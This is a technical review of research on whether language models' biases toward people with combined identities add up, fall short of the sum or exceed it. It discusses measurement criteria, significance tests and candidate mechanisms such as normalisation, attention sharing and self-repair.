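Research on bias often asks whether a model treats people with two marginalised identities worse than either identity alone would predict. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who introduced the term "intersectionality", described such experience in 1989 as "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". Many audits of language models use a weaker test. They report an intersectional effect when people with both identities fare worse than people with only one, without comparing the combined disadvantage with the sum of the two separate ones.

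Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, call this the single-attribute criterion and show that pure addition can satisfy it. Suppose a model rates a woman 3 points higher on anxiety than a reference person, and a Muslim 4 points higher on depression. If the effects add exactly, it rates a Muslim woman 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression. Her distance from the reference is √(3² + 4²) = 5, which exceeds both 3 and 4, so her ratings meet the criterion even though the two effects don't interact.

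The same 5 is 29% below 7, the sum of the two distances. An audit would therefore find a compounding effect if it compared the combination with the larger part, but a shortfall if it used the sum, as Yan and colleagues did.

To see when addition triggers the criterion, let u and v be the two identities' shifts from the reference, with u at least as long as v. If the effects add, the combination's shift is u + v, and

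‖u + v‖² − ‖u‖² = ‖v‖² + 2(u · v)

The combination lies farther away than either part whenever the right-hand side is positive. This happens when the angle between the shifts is below 120 degrees if they have equal length, or below about 112 degrees if their lengths are 3 and 4, so only shifts that strongly oppose each other fail the criterion.

The criterion also misses real interactions. Suppose an interaction moves the Muslim woman's ratings by a further 1.5 points. Her distance from the reference rises from 5 to 6.5 if the interaction points in the same direction as the sum, but only to about 5.2 if it points at a right angle to the sum. If the two identities move anxiety in opposite directions, by +3 and −4, their sum is only 1 point from the reference. An interaction of 1.5 points then cannot move the combination more than 4 points from the reference, so the criterion cannot detect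 it.

### Measuring the distance from the sum

Rahul and colleagues replace the criterion with the additive residual distance. They describe each persona by a list of ratings and fit a regression that gives every identity its own effect on each rating but has no interaction terms. For each pair of identities, they average the differences between the actual and predicted ratings over all personas with both identities. The length of that average is the additive residual distance. In a balanced design with only two attributes, it equals

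‖ȳ_AB − ȳ_A − ȳ_B + ȳ‖

where ȳ_AB is the average for personas with both identities, ȳ_A and ȳ_B are the averages for everyone with each identity, and ȳ is the overall average.

They also change the significance test. Many audits use shuffled identities as a baseline, but shuffling removes the separate effects as well as the interactions, so a real subgroup can easily appear significant even if its effects only add. Rahul and colleagues instead keep the ratings that the regression predicts and randomly flip the signs of the residuals. An interaction shifts everyone in a subgroup in the same direction, so the flips cancel it but leave the separate effects intact. They set the threshold so that, if nothing interacts, the chance of flagging even one subgroup should be about 5%.

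They tested both approaches on 150 synthetic datasets, each with 738 subgroups. These datasets used separate effects taken from real model answers and contained no interactions. They also tested how many interactions each approach would find when some were planted.

| Measure | Significance test | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attribute criterion | Shuffled identities | 66.1 | 48% |
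| Single-attribute criterion | Flipped signs | 0.03 | 32% |
| Additive residual distance | Flipped signs | 0.09 | 84% |

The shuffle test causes most of the false flags, but the criterion itself causes the missed interactions. With sign flips instead of shuffling, the same criterion almost never gives a false flag. Rahul and colleagues acknowledge that the planted pattern favours their measure, because it copies interactions the measure had already found in real answers. In a further test, they planted small interactions at a right angle to a subgroup's shift. The criterion found none of them, while the additive residual distance found 53%. When the interactions pointed along the shift, the criterion found 43% and the distance found 38%.

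They then audited 13 open models with 10,000 synthetic Indian personas, each described by gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste. The models predicted how each person would answer 82 questionnaire items, which give scores for nine traits, including anxiety and extraversion. On these scores, the additive test flagged an average of 3.0% of the 738 subgroups, or 22 per model. The single-attribute criterion with the shuffle test flagged 7.1%, or 52 per model, and only about nine subgroups were on both lists. When applied to the individual items instead of the trait scores, the additive test flagged 7.5%.

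Most pairs of identities had no detectable interaction, but their effects may not add exactly, because the test often missed planted interactions of half a standard deviation. The test also needs enough personas in each subgroup, and the subgroups combining caste with class had too few for a reliable result. Only about half of the flagged subgroups were significant again in a fresh sample, so a single flag is weak evidence.

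### Above or below the sum

The additive residual distance measures only the size of an interaction, so finding the direction requires looking at each trait separately. The most consistent interactions were between gender identity and sexual orientation. The table counts the models in which a subgroup's score was significantly above or below the additive prediction. It covers the 13 open models and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and counts a model only if the test flagged that subgroup.

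| Subgroup | Extraversion: above, below | Anxiety: above, below |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender and queer | 13, 0 | 0, 11 |
| Transgender and heterosexual | 0, 12 | 9, 2 |
| Man and queer | 0, 10 | 9, 0 |
| Man and heterosexual | 7, 0 | 1, 9 |

The alternating pattern is partly arithmetic. The regression measures every identity against the average persona, so in a balanced table the departures from the additive prediction sum to zero in each row and column. With two values of each attribute, all four subgroups depart by the same amount, a quarter of the four-prompt interaction, with alternating signs. Counting each flagged subgroup once per model, anxiety was significantly above the additive prediction in 54 cases and below it in 47. That near balance is unsurprising given the method, and it does not show what happens when a second cue is added to a first.

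A second experiment answers that question because it follows the four-prompt design. Rahul and colleagues took individual personas described as heterosexual men and changed "man" to "transgender person", "heterosexual" to "queer", or both. For extraversion, the median interaction was +0.47 standard deviations, and the interaction was significantly positive in all 13 open models. For anxiety, the median was −0.32, and the interaction was significantly negative in 10 of the models. Changing adult to senior citizen and middle class to upper middle class produced an interaction only about a fifth as large overall.

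They call the anxiety result sub-additive because the models attribute less anxiety to the combination than the sum of the two labels' separate effects. But the positive interaction for extraversion isn't necessarily super-additive. If each label lowers extraversion on its own, a positive interaction means the combined reduction is smaller than the sum of the separate reductions. The meaning of an interaction's sign therefore depends on the signs of the separate effects.

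The anxiety result is also small and depends on the wording. In the main audit, a typical model gave queer transgender personas 0.28 points less anxiety than predicted, on a scale from 0 to 21. Rahul and colleagues also tested 12 of the models with two rewordings of the prompts. Anxiety was below the prediction in seven of these models with the original wording, but in only five with one rewording and one with the other. Gender identity and orientation still interacted in most of the 12 models, so the evidence that they interact is stronger than the evidence for the direction of the effect.

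Changing both caste and class, from a rich Brahmin to a poor working-class Dalit, gave an interaction about as large as the one for gender and orientation, and larger than the one for age and class in 12 of the 13 models. Conscientiousness was higher, and extraversion lower, than expected from adding the separate effects. For depression, the combined effect was significantly above the sum of the separate effects in three models and significantly below it in six.

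### Interactions created by rounding

Questionnaire answers are whole numbers, and rounding can create interactions that are absent from the underlying scores. In an example from Rahul and colleagues, the hidden score on an item is 2.2, two identities each add 0.2, and scores above 2.5 become an answer of 3. Either identity alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, while both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. The answers are super-additive because neither identity changes the answer alone, but together they raise it by 1.

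A slightly higher starting score reverses the result. If the hidden score starts at 2.4, either identity raises it to 2.6 and both raise it to 2.8, so the rounded answers are 2, 3, 3 and 3. Each identity alone adds 1 to the answer, and both together also add 1. The answers are therefore sub-additive, although the hidden scores still add exactly.

In synthetic data with rounded answers, at least 660 of the 738 subgroups departed from addition in this way. Most departures were tiny, but about three per dataset were large enough that the test should detect them. The additive test flagged at least one subgroup in 40% of these datasets, or in 20% when Rahul and colleagues excluded flags explained by rounding. Rounding probably does not explain the lower anxiety of queer transgender personas, because statistical models that treat the answers as ordered categories gave the same sign.

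### Simulated survey respondents

The strongest evidence against addition comes from simulated opinion polls. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) asked eight models how many of 1,000 people with a given profile would choose each answer to a survey question. Each profile listed up to three features, such as race, party and religion. The researchers compared the simulated answers with those of real subgroups in 15 Pew Research Center surveys.

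One study looked for addition in the models' errors. Let e_A be the difference between the simulated and real answers of people with feature A, and define e_B and e_AB in the same way for people with feature B and with both features. If a model used both features, e_AB should resemble e_A + e_B, and if it ignored one, e_AB should resemble e_A or e_B alone. In 75% to 82% of cases, depending on the model, e_AB had a higher cosine similarity with the closer of e_A and e_B than with their sum.

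That percentage needs a baseline, because the better of two single errors has an advantage over their sum. Rennard and Xypolopoulos built artificial cases from GPT-4o-mini's errors and the variation between its repeated runs. The better single error beat the sum in 40% of cases when the errors added, and in 84% when one feature had no effect. GPT-4o-mini's own figure was 78%, which is 0.87 of the way from the 40% for addition to the 84% for dropping a feature. With baselines based on each model's own noise, all eight models fell between 0.83 and 0.95 on this scale.

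Two other results also suggest a shortfall but are harder to interpret. The pair's error was typically only 0.59 times as long as e_A + e_B, and the least-squares weights on e_A and e_B summed to about 1 rather than 2. The difficulty is that all of a model's errors have much in common. Even the error for an unrelated feature had a median cosine of 0.84 with the pair's error. Adding e_A and e_B counts this common part twice, and the same may happen in Yan and colleagues' reconstruction fit.

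Suppose each error consists of the common part and a part specific to the feature, and the specific parts are perpendicular and equally long. With a cosine of 0.84, the length ratio is about 0.54 and the total weight about 1.06 if the specific parts add exactly, compared with about 0.52 and 1 if the language model drops one feature. The observed values therefore do not distinguish between the two explanations.

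The comparison of cosines is more robust. Rennard and Xypolopoulos repeated it after subtracting the error for the average American from the sum, which removes the double counting, and the models' values were still between 0.80 and 0.95. They also compared each simulated subgroup with the model's own simulation of an average American, which is close to the four-prompt design. In GPT-4o-mini, the sum of the two features' effects beat the better single effect in only 9.3% of cases. Given that model's noise, it would have done so in 29.7% of cases if the effects added exactly.

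Real respondents came much closer to addition. The sum fit best in 44.4% of cases, compared with the 49.3% expected from exact addition with the same sampling noise, and the median weight on each feature was 0.95. The effects in people were nearly additive even though shares of answers cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Those limits may matter more for the models, which exaggerated the effects of most features. Political party, for instance, moved the simulated answers by an average of 13 percentage points, compared with 7 in the real surveys.

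Simulating one respondent at a time instead of 1,000 at once, or reading the probabilities of the answer options directly, gave similar figures. Telling the model to combine both identities did not help. With three features, the full sum was the best match in only 8% to 10% of cases. It would be the best match in 67% of cases if the model added the features exactly, and in 7% if it used just one feature.

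### How far the scale decides the verdict

The table sets these results beside Yan and colleagues' two measures of film recommendations.

| Experiment | Cues | Scale | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boix-Adsera and Tessler | Irrelevant text | Log-odds | Mostly additive |
| Buecheler and colleagues | Sales claims | Log-odds and price | No detectable interaction |
| Rahul and colleagues | Stated identities | Questionnaire scores | Few detectable interactions, in both directions |
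| Rennard and Xypolopoulos | Stated identities | Shares of answers | Well below the sum |
| Yan and colleagues | Implied identities | Distance between lists | 28% to 38% below the sum |
| Yan and colleagues | Implied identities | Share of tagged films | No detectable shortfall |

Sub-additivity is therefore not a general rule for language models. The last two rows come from the same kind of dialogue, but the combined effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects on only one of the two scales. Effects are most often nearly additive in log-odds, which is consistent with Bigelow and colleagues' results for steering combined with examples in the prompt.

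The scale cannot explain every difference, because the experiments also used different cues. Irrelevant animals have weak effects and are uninformative about each other, while a stated party and a stated religion are strong cues with overlapping implications. Rescoring one experiment on another's scale would separate these explanations. Rennard and Xypolopoulos already have the probabilities of the answer options for several models, so they could test whether one feature still dominates when the effects are measured in log-odds.

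## Why behaviour can fall short of the sum

When Yan and colleagues measured the distance between lists of film recommendations, two cues together moved the lists 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate effects, but the share of tagged films showed no such shortfall. The cause may lie in the activations or in the readout, or the model may add the two effects and the measurement may hide it. Several mechanisms could produce a shortfall of this size, and they would leave different traces in the activations and the log-odds.

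### Incidental changes to the list

Even without random sampling, any rewording of the prompt can change a title, and each title affects the ones after it. Suppose that any change of prompt moves the list by a distance of 0.10, and that each cue adds another 0.05. Each single-cue list is then 0.15 from the neutral list, and the two distances sum to 0.30. The mixed list, which has both cues, is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.20 from the neutral list. This is a third below the sum, even though the cues' own effects add exactly, because the sum counts the 0.10 from changing the prompt twice.

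If the two cues add exactly, the shortfall equals the floor divided by the sum of the two single-cue distances. For the floor to explain the whole shortfall of 28% to 38%, it would have to be 56% to 76% of the average single-cue distance.

To decide whether a group's cues have any effect on their own, Yan and colleagues compare the cued distance with a baseline computed from neutral answers. But they do not describe subtracting a floor when they compare the mixed distance with the sum.

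That test's results suggest that the floor matters. In Llama, White and adult cues had no detectable effect even with five cues in a dialogue, and the controls in the mixed-cue experiment have only two cues. Ten of the 26 combinations include White or adult cues, so in those ten, one of the two distances in the sum may be almost entirely incidental. In the illustration, a cue with no effect has a distance of 0.10 and the other cue has a distance of 0.15, for a sum of 0.25. The mixed list has a distance of 0.15, which is 40% below that sum.

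A floor could also explain why the shortfall seems to grow with the predicted distance. Yan and colleagues found regression slopes of 0.39 to 0.49, which could mean that the model compresses strong effects more than weak ones. A floor that varies between dialogues could produce a similar slope even if the cues add exactly. It could vary because some neutral lists are unusual and lie far from every other list. For example, suppose the two cues' effects total 0.10 in each of three dialogues, with floors of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. The single-cue distances then sum to 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and the mixed distances are 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. The slope is exactly one half, and the shortfall grows from 25% to about 38%. Real differences in the cues' effects across dialogues would raise the slope, and unrelated noise in the single-cue distances would lower it.

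One objection is that the mixed dialogue differs from the neutral one in four user turns, while each control differs in only two. If incidental change were proportional to the number of altered turns, the mixed list would have twice the floor and the shortfall would disappear. Researchers could settle this by comparing neutral dialogues whose filler differs in two or four turns, then subtracting the matching floor from each distance.

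### How cosine distance combines two shifts

The measure of distance is one minus the cosine between two text embeddings. For a small angle θ in radians, this is about θ²/2, so doubling a small shift roughly quadruples the distance. Let a and b be the shifts that two cues cause in the embedding, and let φ be the angle between them. If both shifts are small and perpendicular to the neutral embedding, and they add exactly, then

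distance with both cues ≈ ½(‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2‖a‖‖b‖ cos φ)

The distances therefore add when the shifts are perpendicular, because the distances depend on squared lengths, which, unlike lengths, add at right angles. The same formula explains why a floor can be roughly constant. Incidental changes are unrelated to the cues, so they are nearly perpendicular to the cues' shifts and add only their own squared length.

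The approximation fails for larger shifts. The table shows this with a neutral embedding of length one and two shifts of equal length. The shifts always add exactly as vectors.

| Length of each shift | Sum of the two distances | Joint distance, same direction | Joint distance, perpendicular | Joint distance, opposite directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.039 | 0.072 (84% above) | 0.038 (3% below) | 0 |
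| 0.5 | 0.211 | 0.293 (39% above) | 0.184 (13% below) | 0 |
| 1 | 0.586 | 0.553 (6% below) | 0.423 (28% below) | 0 |

Exact addition can thus look strongly super-additive or disappear, depending on the angle. For small shifts of equal length, a shortfall of 28% to 38% requires an angle of 106 to 112 degrees, so the cues oppose each other only slightly. A child cue that favours animated films and a race cue that favours adult dramas might oppose each other in this way. For large shifts, a right angle produces a shortfall almost as large.

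The test is to compute the interaction from the four embeddings before turning them into distances, and average it over many dialogues. If the vectors add, the shortfall came from the distance measure, and neither the activations nor the log-odds have to contain any interaction.

### The probability scale

Effects that add in log-odds rarely add in probability. The table shows how the probability of an answer changes from three starting points when two cues each raise its log-odds by 2.

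| Neutral probability | With one cue | With both | Sum of separate rises (points) | Joint rise (points) | Joint rise compared with sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.1% | 98.2% | 76.2 | 48.2 | 37% below |
| 11.9% | 50% | 88.1% | 76.2 | 76.2 | equal |
| 1.8% | 11.9% | 50% | 20.2 | 48.2 | 138% above |

From a 50% baseline, each cue alone raises the probability most of the way to 100%, so the second cue adds little. From 1.8%, the first cue raises the probability into the range where a further step in log-odds changes it most. For cues that favour the same answer, the joint rise in probability is below the sum of the separate rises when the average of the neutral and joint log-odds is above zero, and above the sum when it is below zero.

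The additive equations of Bigelow and colleagues and of Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest that log-odds are a reasonable scale for several kinds of influence. But measuring in probabilities instead is a weak explanation for why the film results fall short of the sum. Most titles are unlikely under a neutral prompt, so if two cues that favour the same title add in log-odds, they should usually raise its probability by more than the sum of their separate effects.

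Always choosing the most probable token makes the effect more abrupt. If a title trails its rival by 3 in log-odds, neither cue alone puts it on the list, but both together do. If it trails by 1, either cue is enough and adding the other changes nothing, so the joint effect is half the sum of the separate effects. An average over many dialogues mixes both cases.

This non-linearity comes after the measured activation, in the softmax and the choice of token, so the final activations and the log-odds would still add exactly. Researchers can test for it by recording the log-odds of the candidate titles, not just the finished lists.

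### Competition for five places

A list of five films has limited room to reflect two attributes at once. Suppose each place goes to an unmarked film, a race-tagged film or a gender-tagged film in proportion to weights of 8, 1 and 1, and each cue multiplies the matching weight by 4. Tagged films take 20% of the places with no cue, 38.5% with either cue and 50% with both. The rise with both cues is 30 points, which is 19% less than the sum of the separate rises (about 37 points). The race cue still raises the log-odds of a race-tagged film over an unmarked one by the same amount whether or not the gender cue is present.

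The clearest sign of competition is the correlation of −0.28 to −0.49 between race-tagged and gender-tagged shares in five of the six combinations in Llama's race-and-gender dialogues. But a fixed number of places produces such correlations even if neither cue weakens the other. Suppose each place independently goes to a race-tagged film with probability p, to a gender-tagged film with probability p, or to neither. The correlation between the two counts is then

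−p / (1 − p)

which is −0.28 when p is 22% and −0.49 when p is 33%. The correlations are therefore good evidence that the two kinds of film take places from each other, but they do not measure how much of a cue's effect is lost.

Tagged films are too rare for competition to explain much on average. In Llama's race-and-gender dialogues, the cues raised the race-tagged share by 0.03 and the gender-tagged share by 0.10, a combined increase of about two-thirds of a film per list. Competition is a more plausible explanation in the dialogues with Black and female cues, where race content seemed to displace gender content.

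Embedding distance changes with every replaced film, tagged or not, so it can approach its limit much sooner. Suppose each cue alone replaces 60% of the neutral list, and the two cues' replacements are independent. Together they replace 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84% of the list, which is 30% below the sum of 120%. If the distance grows in proportion to the number of films replaced, replacement rates of 56% to 76% per cue would reproduce the whole reported range. Yan and colleagues do not report how many films each cue replaced, but they could count them from the lists.

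Competition also arises after the measured activation, partly in the softmax and partly because each title affects the next, so the activation at the last prompt token can still contain an exact sum. Researchers could remove this competition by asking about one film at a time, allowing only "yes" or "no" as answers, and measuring the cues' effects on the log-odds of "yes".

### Compression already present in the activations

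The mechanisms so far are compatible with exact addition at the measured layer, but the fitted weights suggest that the addition may be inexact. In Llama's race-and-gender dialogues, the weights averaged 0.84 and 0.80, so each cue appeared to lose 16% to 20% of its effect when the other was present.

Cosine distance makes the shortfall in the recommendations look larger than that loss, because the distance depends on roughly the square of a small shift's length. A shift that keeps 82% of its length keeps only about 67% of its distance (0.82² ≈ 0.67). A shortfall of 28% to 38% in distance therefore corresponds to a shift that is 15% to 21% too short, close to the loss estimated from the weights. The compression in the activations could account for the whole behavioural shortfall if the two cues' shifts in the output are small and nearly perpendicular, and the later layers pass on every change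 in proportion.

The match may be a coincidence. Noise lowers the weights even when cues add exactly, and the calculation ignores the part of the mixed contrast that neither single-cue contrast explains. But given these numbers, a 30% shortfall in distance is not evidence of a non-linear readout, even when the activations look largely additive.

### Normalisation

Transformers rescale the activation before each block uses it. RMSNorm, a common method, divides the activation by the root mean square of its entries. A cue that lengthens the activation therefore shrinks everything else in it, including the effect of another cue.

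To see how large this effect can be, suppose two contrasts are perpendicular to each other and to the neutral activation, and each is ε times as long as the activation. After normalisation, the part of the vector that comes from cue A is smaller when cue B is present, by a factor of

√((1 + ε²) / (1 + 2ε²))

The loss is 0.005% when the contrasts are 1% as long as the activation, 0.5% at 10%, 9% at 50% and 18% at 100%. It can't exceed 29%, however long the contrasts are. If cue B's contrast instead points the same way as the activation, and so lengthens it, a 1% contrast reduces cue A's effect by about 1%.

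The 1% figure comes from Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiment and is for an average difference, and averaging cancels whatever varies between pairs. Yan and colleagues also changed much more text than a name, so their contrasts are probably longer relative to the activation. They computed a similar ratio for each dialogue, so they could check whether any contrasts are long enough for normalisation to matter.

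Normalisation can partly offset the removal of a network component. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) removed the output of one attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) and froze all later components except the normalisation factor. Part of the lost difference between token scores returned, because the final vector was shorter without the head's output and normalisation amplified what remained.

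The effect of normalisation varies in size between settings. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) attributes at most 4.5% of the compensation it examined to normalisation. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a steering vector for Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked poorly when added between layers 24 and 25, but recovered most of its performance when inserted just after layer 25's input normalisation. This shows that normalisation can weaken a single vector, but not how two vectors combine.

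Normalisation happens both before and after the measured activation. Researchers could test its effect by running the mixed prompt with every normalisation factor fixed at its value from the neutral prompt. If the contrasts are short, this should change almost nothing.

### Attention shared among cues

An attention head gives each available token a weight, and its weights sum to 1. More attention to one cue leaves less for the others. Suppose a cue alone receives a share s of a head's attention. If a second, equally prominent cue appears and nothing else changes, each cue receives

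s / (1 + s)

Each cue's contribution falls by the same fraction, s / (1 + s), where s is the share of attention the cue receives on its own. A cue with a 5% share loses about 5% of its effect, and one with a 50% share loses a third.

That calculation treats the second cue as extra text, but in the matched dialogues it replaces neutral filler, which also receives attention. For example, if the raw weights are 2 for a cue, 1 for a turn of filler and 3 for the rest of the prompt, one cue with one turn of filler receives 2/6 of the attention. When a second cue replaces the filler, each cue receives 2/7, a loss of 14%. If the second cue were added and the filler kept, each cue would receive 2/8, a loss of 25%. Matched filler therefore reduces this loss, and removes it if a turn of filler attracts as much attention as a cue.

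A share of 19% to 25% would produce weights of 0.84 and 0.80 in the simpler calculation. Neither Yan and colleagues nor Xu reports how attention to one cue changes when another appears, so there is no direct evidence for or against this explanation.

If cues share attention below the measured layer, the fitted weights would fall, while sharing above it would leave them at 1 but reduce the joint effect on the log-odds. Cues could also compete each time the model writes a new token, because later tokens can still attend to the prompt, as in Xu's persona experiments. A direct test would run the mixed prompt while holding each head's attention to each cue at the value it has when that cue appears alone, even if the attention weights then summed to more than 1.

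### Cues that repeat each other

Two cues should not add if they are partly the same evidence. Suppose each cue is 8 times as common among people who would enjoy a certain film as among other people. If the cues were independent, both together would multiply the odds by 64. But if the second cue usually accompanies the first, whether or not the user would enjoy the film, the second might multiply the odds by only another 1.5, for a total of 12. Each cue alone adds about 2.1 to the log-odds and both together add about 2.5, so even an ideal predictor would fall 40% below the sum.

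Two cues can overlap even when they signal different attributes. The taxonomy lists trips to the mall as a sign of an adolescent, and a model might also associate them with girls. Two cues could also both suggest that the user wants a more personal answer. In either case, adding the single-cue contrasts would count part of the evidence twice.

Overlap between identities probably doesn't fully explain the shortfall, at least when the identities are stated. If the models that Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested had only reproduced the overlap in the population, real respondents' answers should also have fallen well below the sum, but they came close to it. Results may differ for implied identities, because a model also has to infer what the cues mean.

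This non-linearity would usually occur before the measured activation, because earlier layers have combined information from the whole conversation. Both the fitted weights and the log-odds would therefore fall short of the sum. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing related pairs of cues with unrelated pairs that have equally strong separate effects. Only the related pairs should show a large shortfall.

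### Later layers that offset a change

When researchers remove part of a network, later parts tend to compensate, which is called self-repair. Later layers could respond to cues in a similar way, reducing their influence on the answer. If these layers cancelled the same share of every change, the effects would still add up, so they produce a shortfall only if they cancel a larger share of larger changes. For example, suppose two cues each cause a change of 1, and later layers cancel 10% of a change of 1 but 40% of a change of 2. The separate effects are then 0.9 each and the joint effect is 1.2, a third below their sum of 1.8.

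Ahmad and colleagues measured the shape of this response. They asked four models to judge pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the attribute asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the score gap between the right and wrong verdicts. They set these neurons to values between those for the true and false statements, and measured how the contributions of later units to the verdict changed.

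Of the 81 later units that the neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably, with 52 opposing the neurons' signal and 16 reinforcing it. Straight lines fitted at three settings explained 65% to 91% of the variance at two other settings, depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues therefore argue that self-repair usually happens because the opposing units already push against the signal in the intact model and push less when it weakens, not because an emergency backup switches on. A linear offset like this would still let the effects of two cues add up.

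The researchers also found that, in models with two important neurons, small changes to both produced a larger response in the later units than the sum of the responses to changing each alone. Such an offset could cause a shortfall. But the two neurons carry the same signal, and the researchers say the excess arises because one neuron still carries part of that signal when they change only the other. This differs from having two cues for separate attributes. The straight-line pattern also held only within the natural range of activations, and the study tested its four main models on a single kind of question.

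*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes self-repair differently. It removes a main circuit to find components that previously had little effect and become important once that circuit is gone. Such conditional backups create interactions and so break addition, whereas a permanent, proportional offset preserves it. However, removing a circuit is usually a much larger disturbance than adding a cue.

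Some offsetting also occurs during ordinary processing. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, adjacent layers tended to write in opposing directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When one layer's contribution was scaled from zero to twice its normal size, the next layer's opposition, measured as a cosine, changed roughly linearly. Because a cosine ignores length, this does not prove that the size of the next layer's response was proportional to the scaled contribution.

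The opposition began to weaken when they more than doubled the contribution. If two cues together pushed a layer that far, the next layer would cancel a smaller fraction of the joint change, and the joint effect would exceed the sum of their separate effects.

Patrawala and colleagues did not find this mechanism in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models. But the fitted weights were below 1 in all five models, including Phi-4, so corrections between adjacent layers are unlikely to be the general cause of the low weights. Yan and colleagues did not report the distance shortfall for Phi-4. Measuring it there would show whether the shortfall also occurs without this mechanism.

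A network may also respond little to small changes in its activations and abruptly to larger ones. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved the activation after the first layer from one prompt's value to another's. The output barely changed within some regions and changed sharply at their boundaries. These boundaries became sharper with training and in larger models.

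As with rounded questionnaire answers, the result would depend on the starting point and the strength of the cues. Two weak cues are super-additive if they cross a boundary only together, and two strong cues are sub-additive if each crosses it alone. The mixed distance was at or above the sum in 15% to 32% of the film dialogues. Weak cues crossing a boundary together may explain some of these cases, but noise would also produce some.

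*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that tolerance to a change depends on its direction, based on experiments that rotated activations in an early layer without changing their length. It also notes, citing earlier work, that the tolerance is more pronounced when more layers separate the change from the measurement. The film experiment's procedure for choosing layers tends to favour late ones, so much of this response to a cue would have happened before the layer where activations were measured.

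### Tests that would separate the explanations

Non-linearity from incidental changes and cosine geometry arises when the finished answer is scored. Non-linearity from the probability scale and competition for places arises after the measured activation but before the answer is complete. Overlap between cues has its effect mostly before the measured activation. Normalisation, shared attention and offsetting can act before or after it.

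Replacing the activation at the measured layer with the additive prediction would help locate the cause. If the recommendations then move by the full sum, the cause is the interaction that had already formed by that layer. If they still fall short, the cause may lie in later layers, although later tokens can still attend to the original cues.

In the table, the weights are those expected without noise, which would lower them in every row.

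| Explanation | Predicted internal weights | Predicted log-odds | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental changes to the list | 1 | Add | Measure the distance between lists from reworded neutral dialogues, then subtract it |
| Cosine geometry | 1 | Add | Compute the interaction from the embeddings before turning them into distances |
| Probability scale | 1 | Add | Record the log-odds of candidate titles |
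| Competition for places | 1 | Add for each title against an unmarked one | Ask about one film at a time |
| Normalisation | Just below 1 for short contrasts | Slightly below the sum | Fix the normalisation factors at their neutral values |
| Shared attention | Below 1 if it acts in earlier layers, 1 if only later | Below the sum | Hold attention to each cue at its single-cue value |
| Overlap between cues | Below 1 | Below the sum | Compare related and unrelated pairs of equally strong cues |
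| Proportional offset in later layers | 1 | Add | Vary the strength of the change and check that the response follows a straight line |
| Offset in later layers that grows faster than the change | 1 | Below the sum | Vary the strength of the change and check that the response curves upwards |
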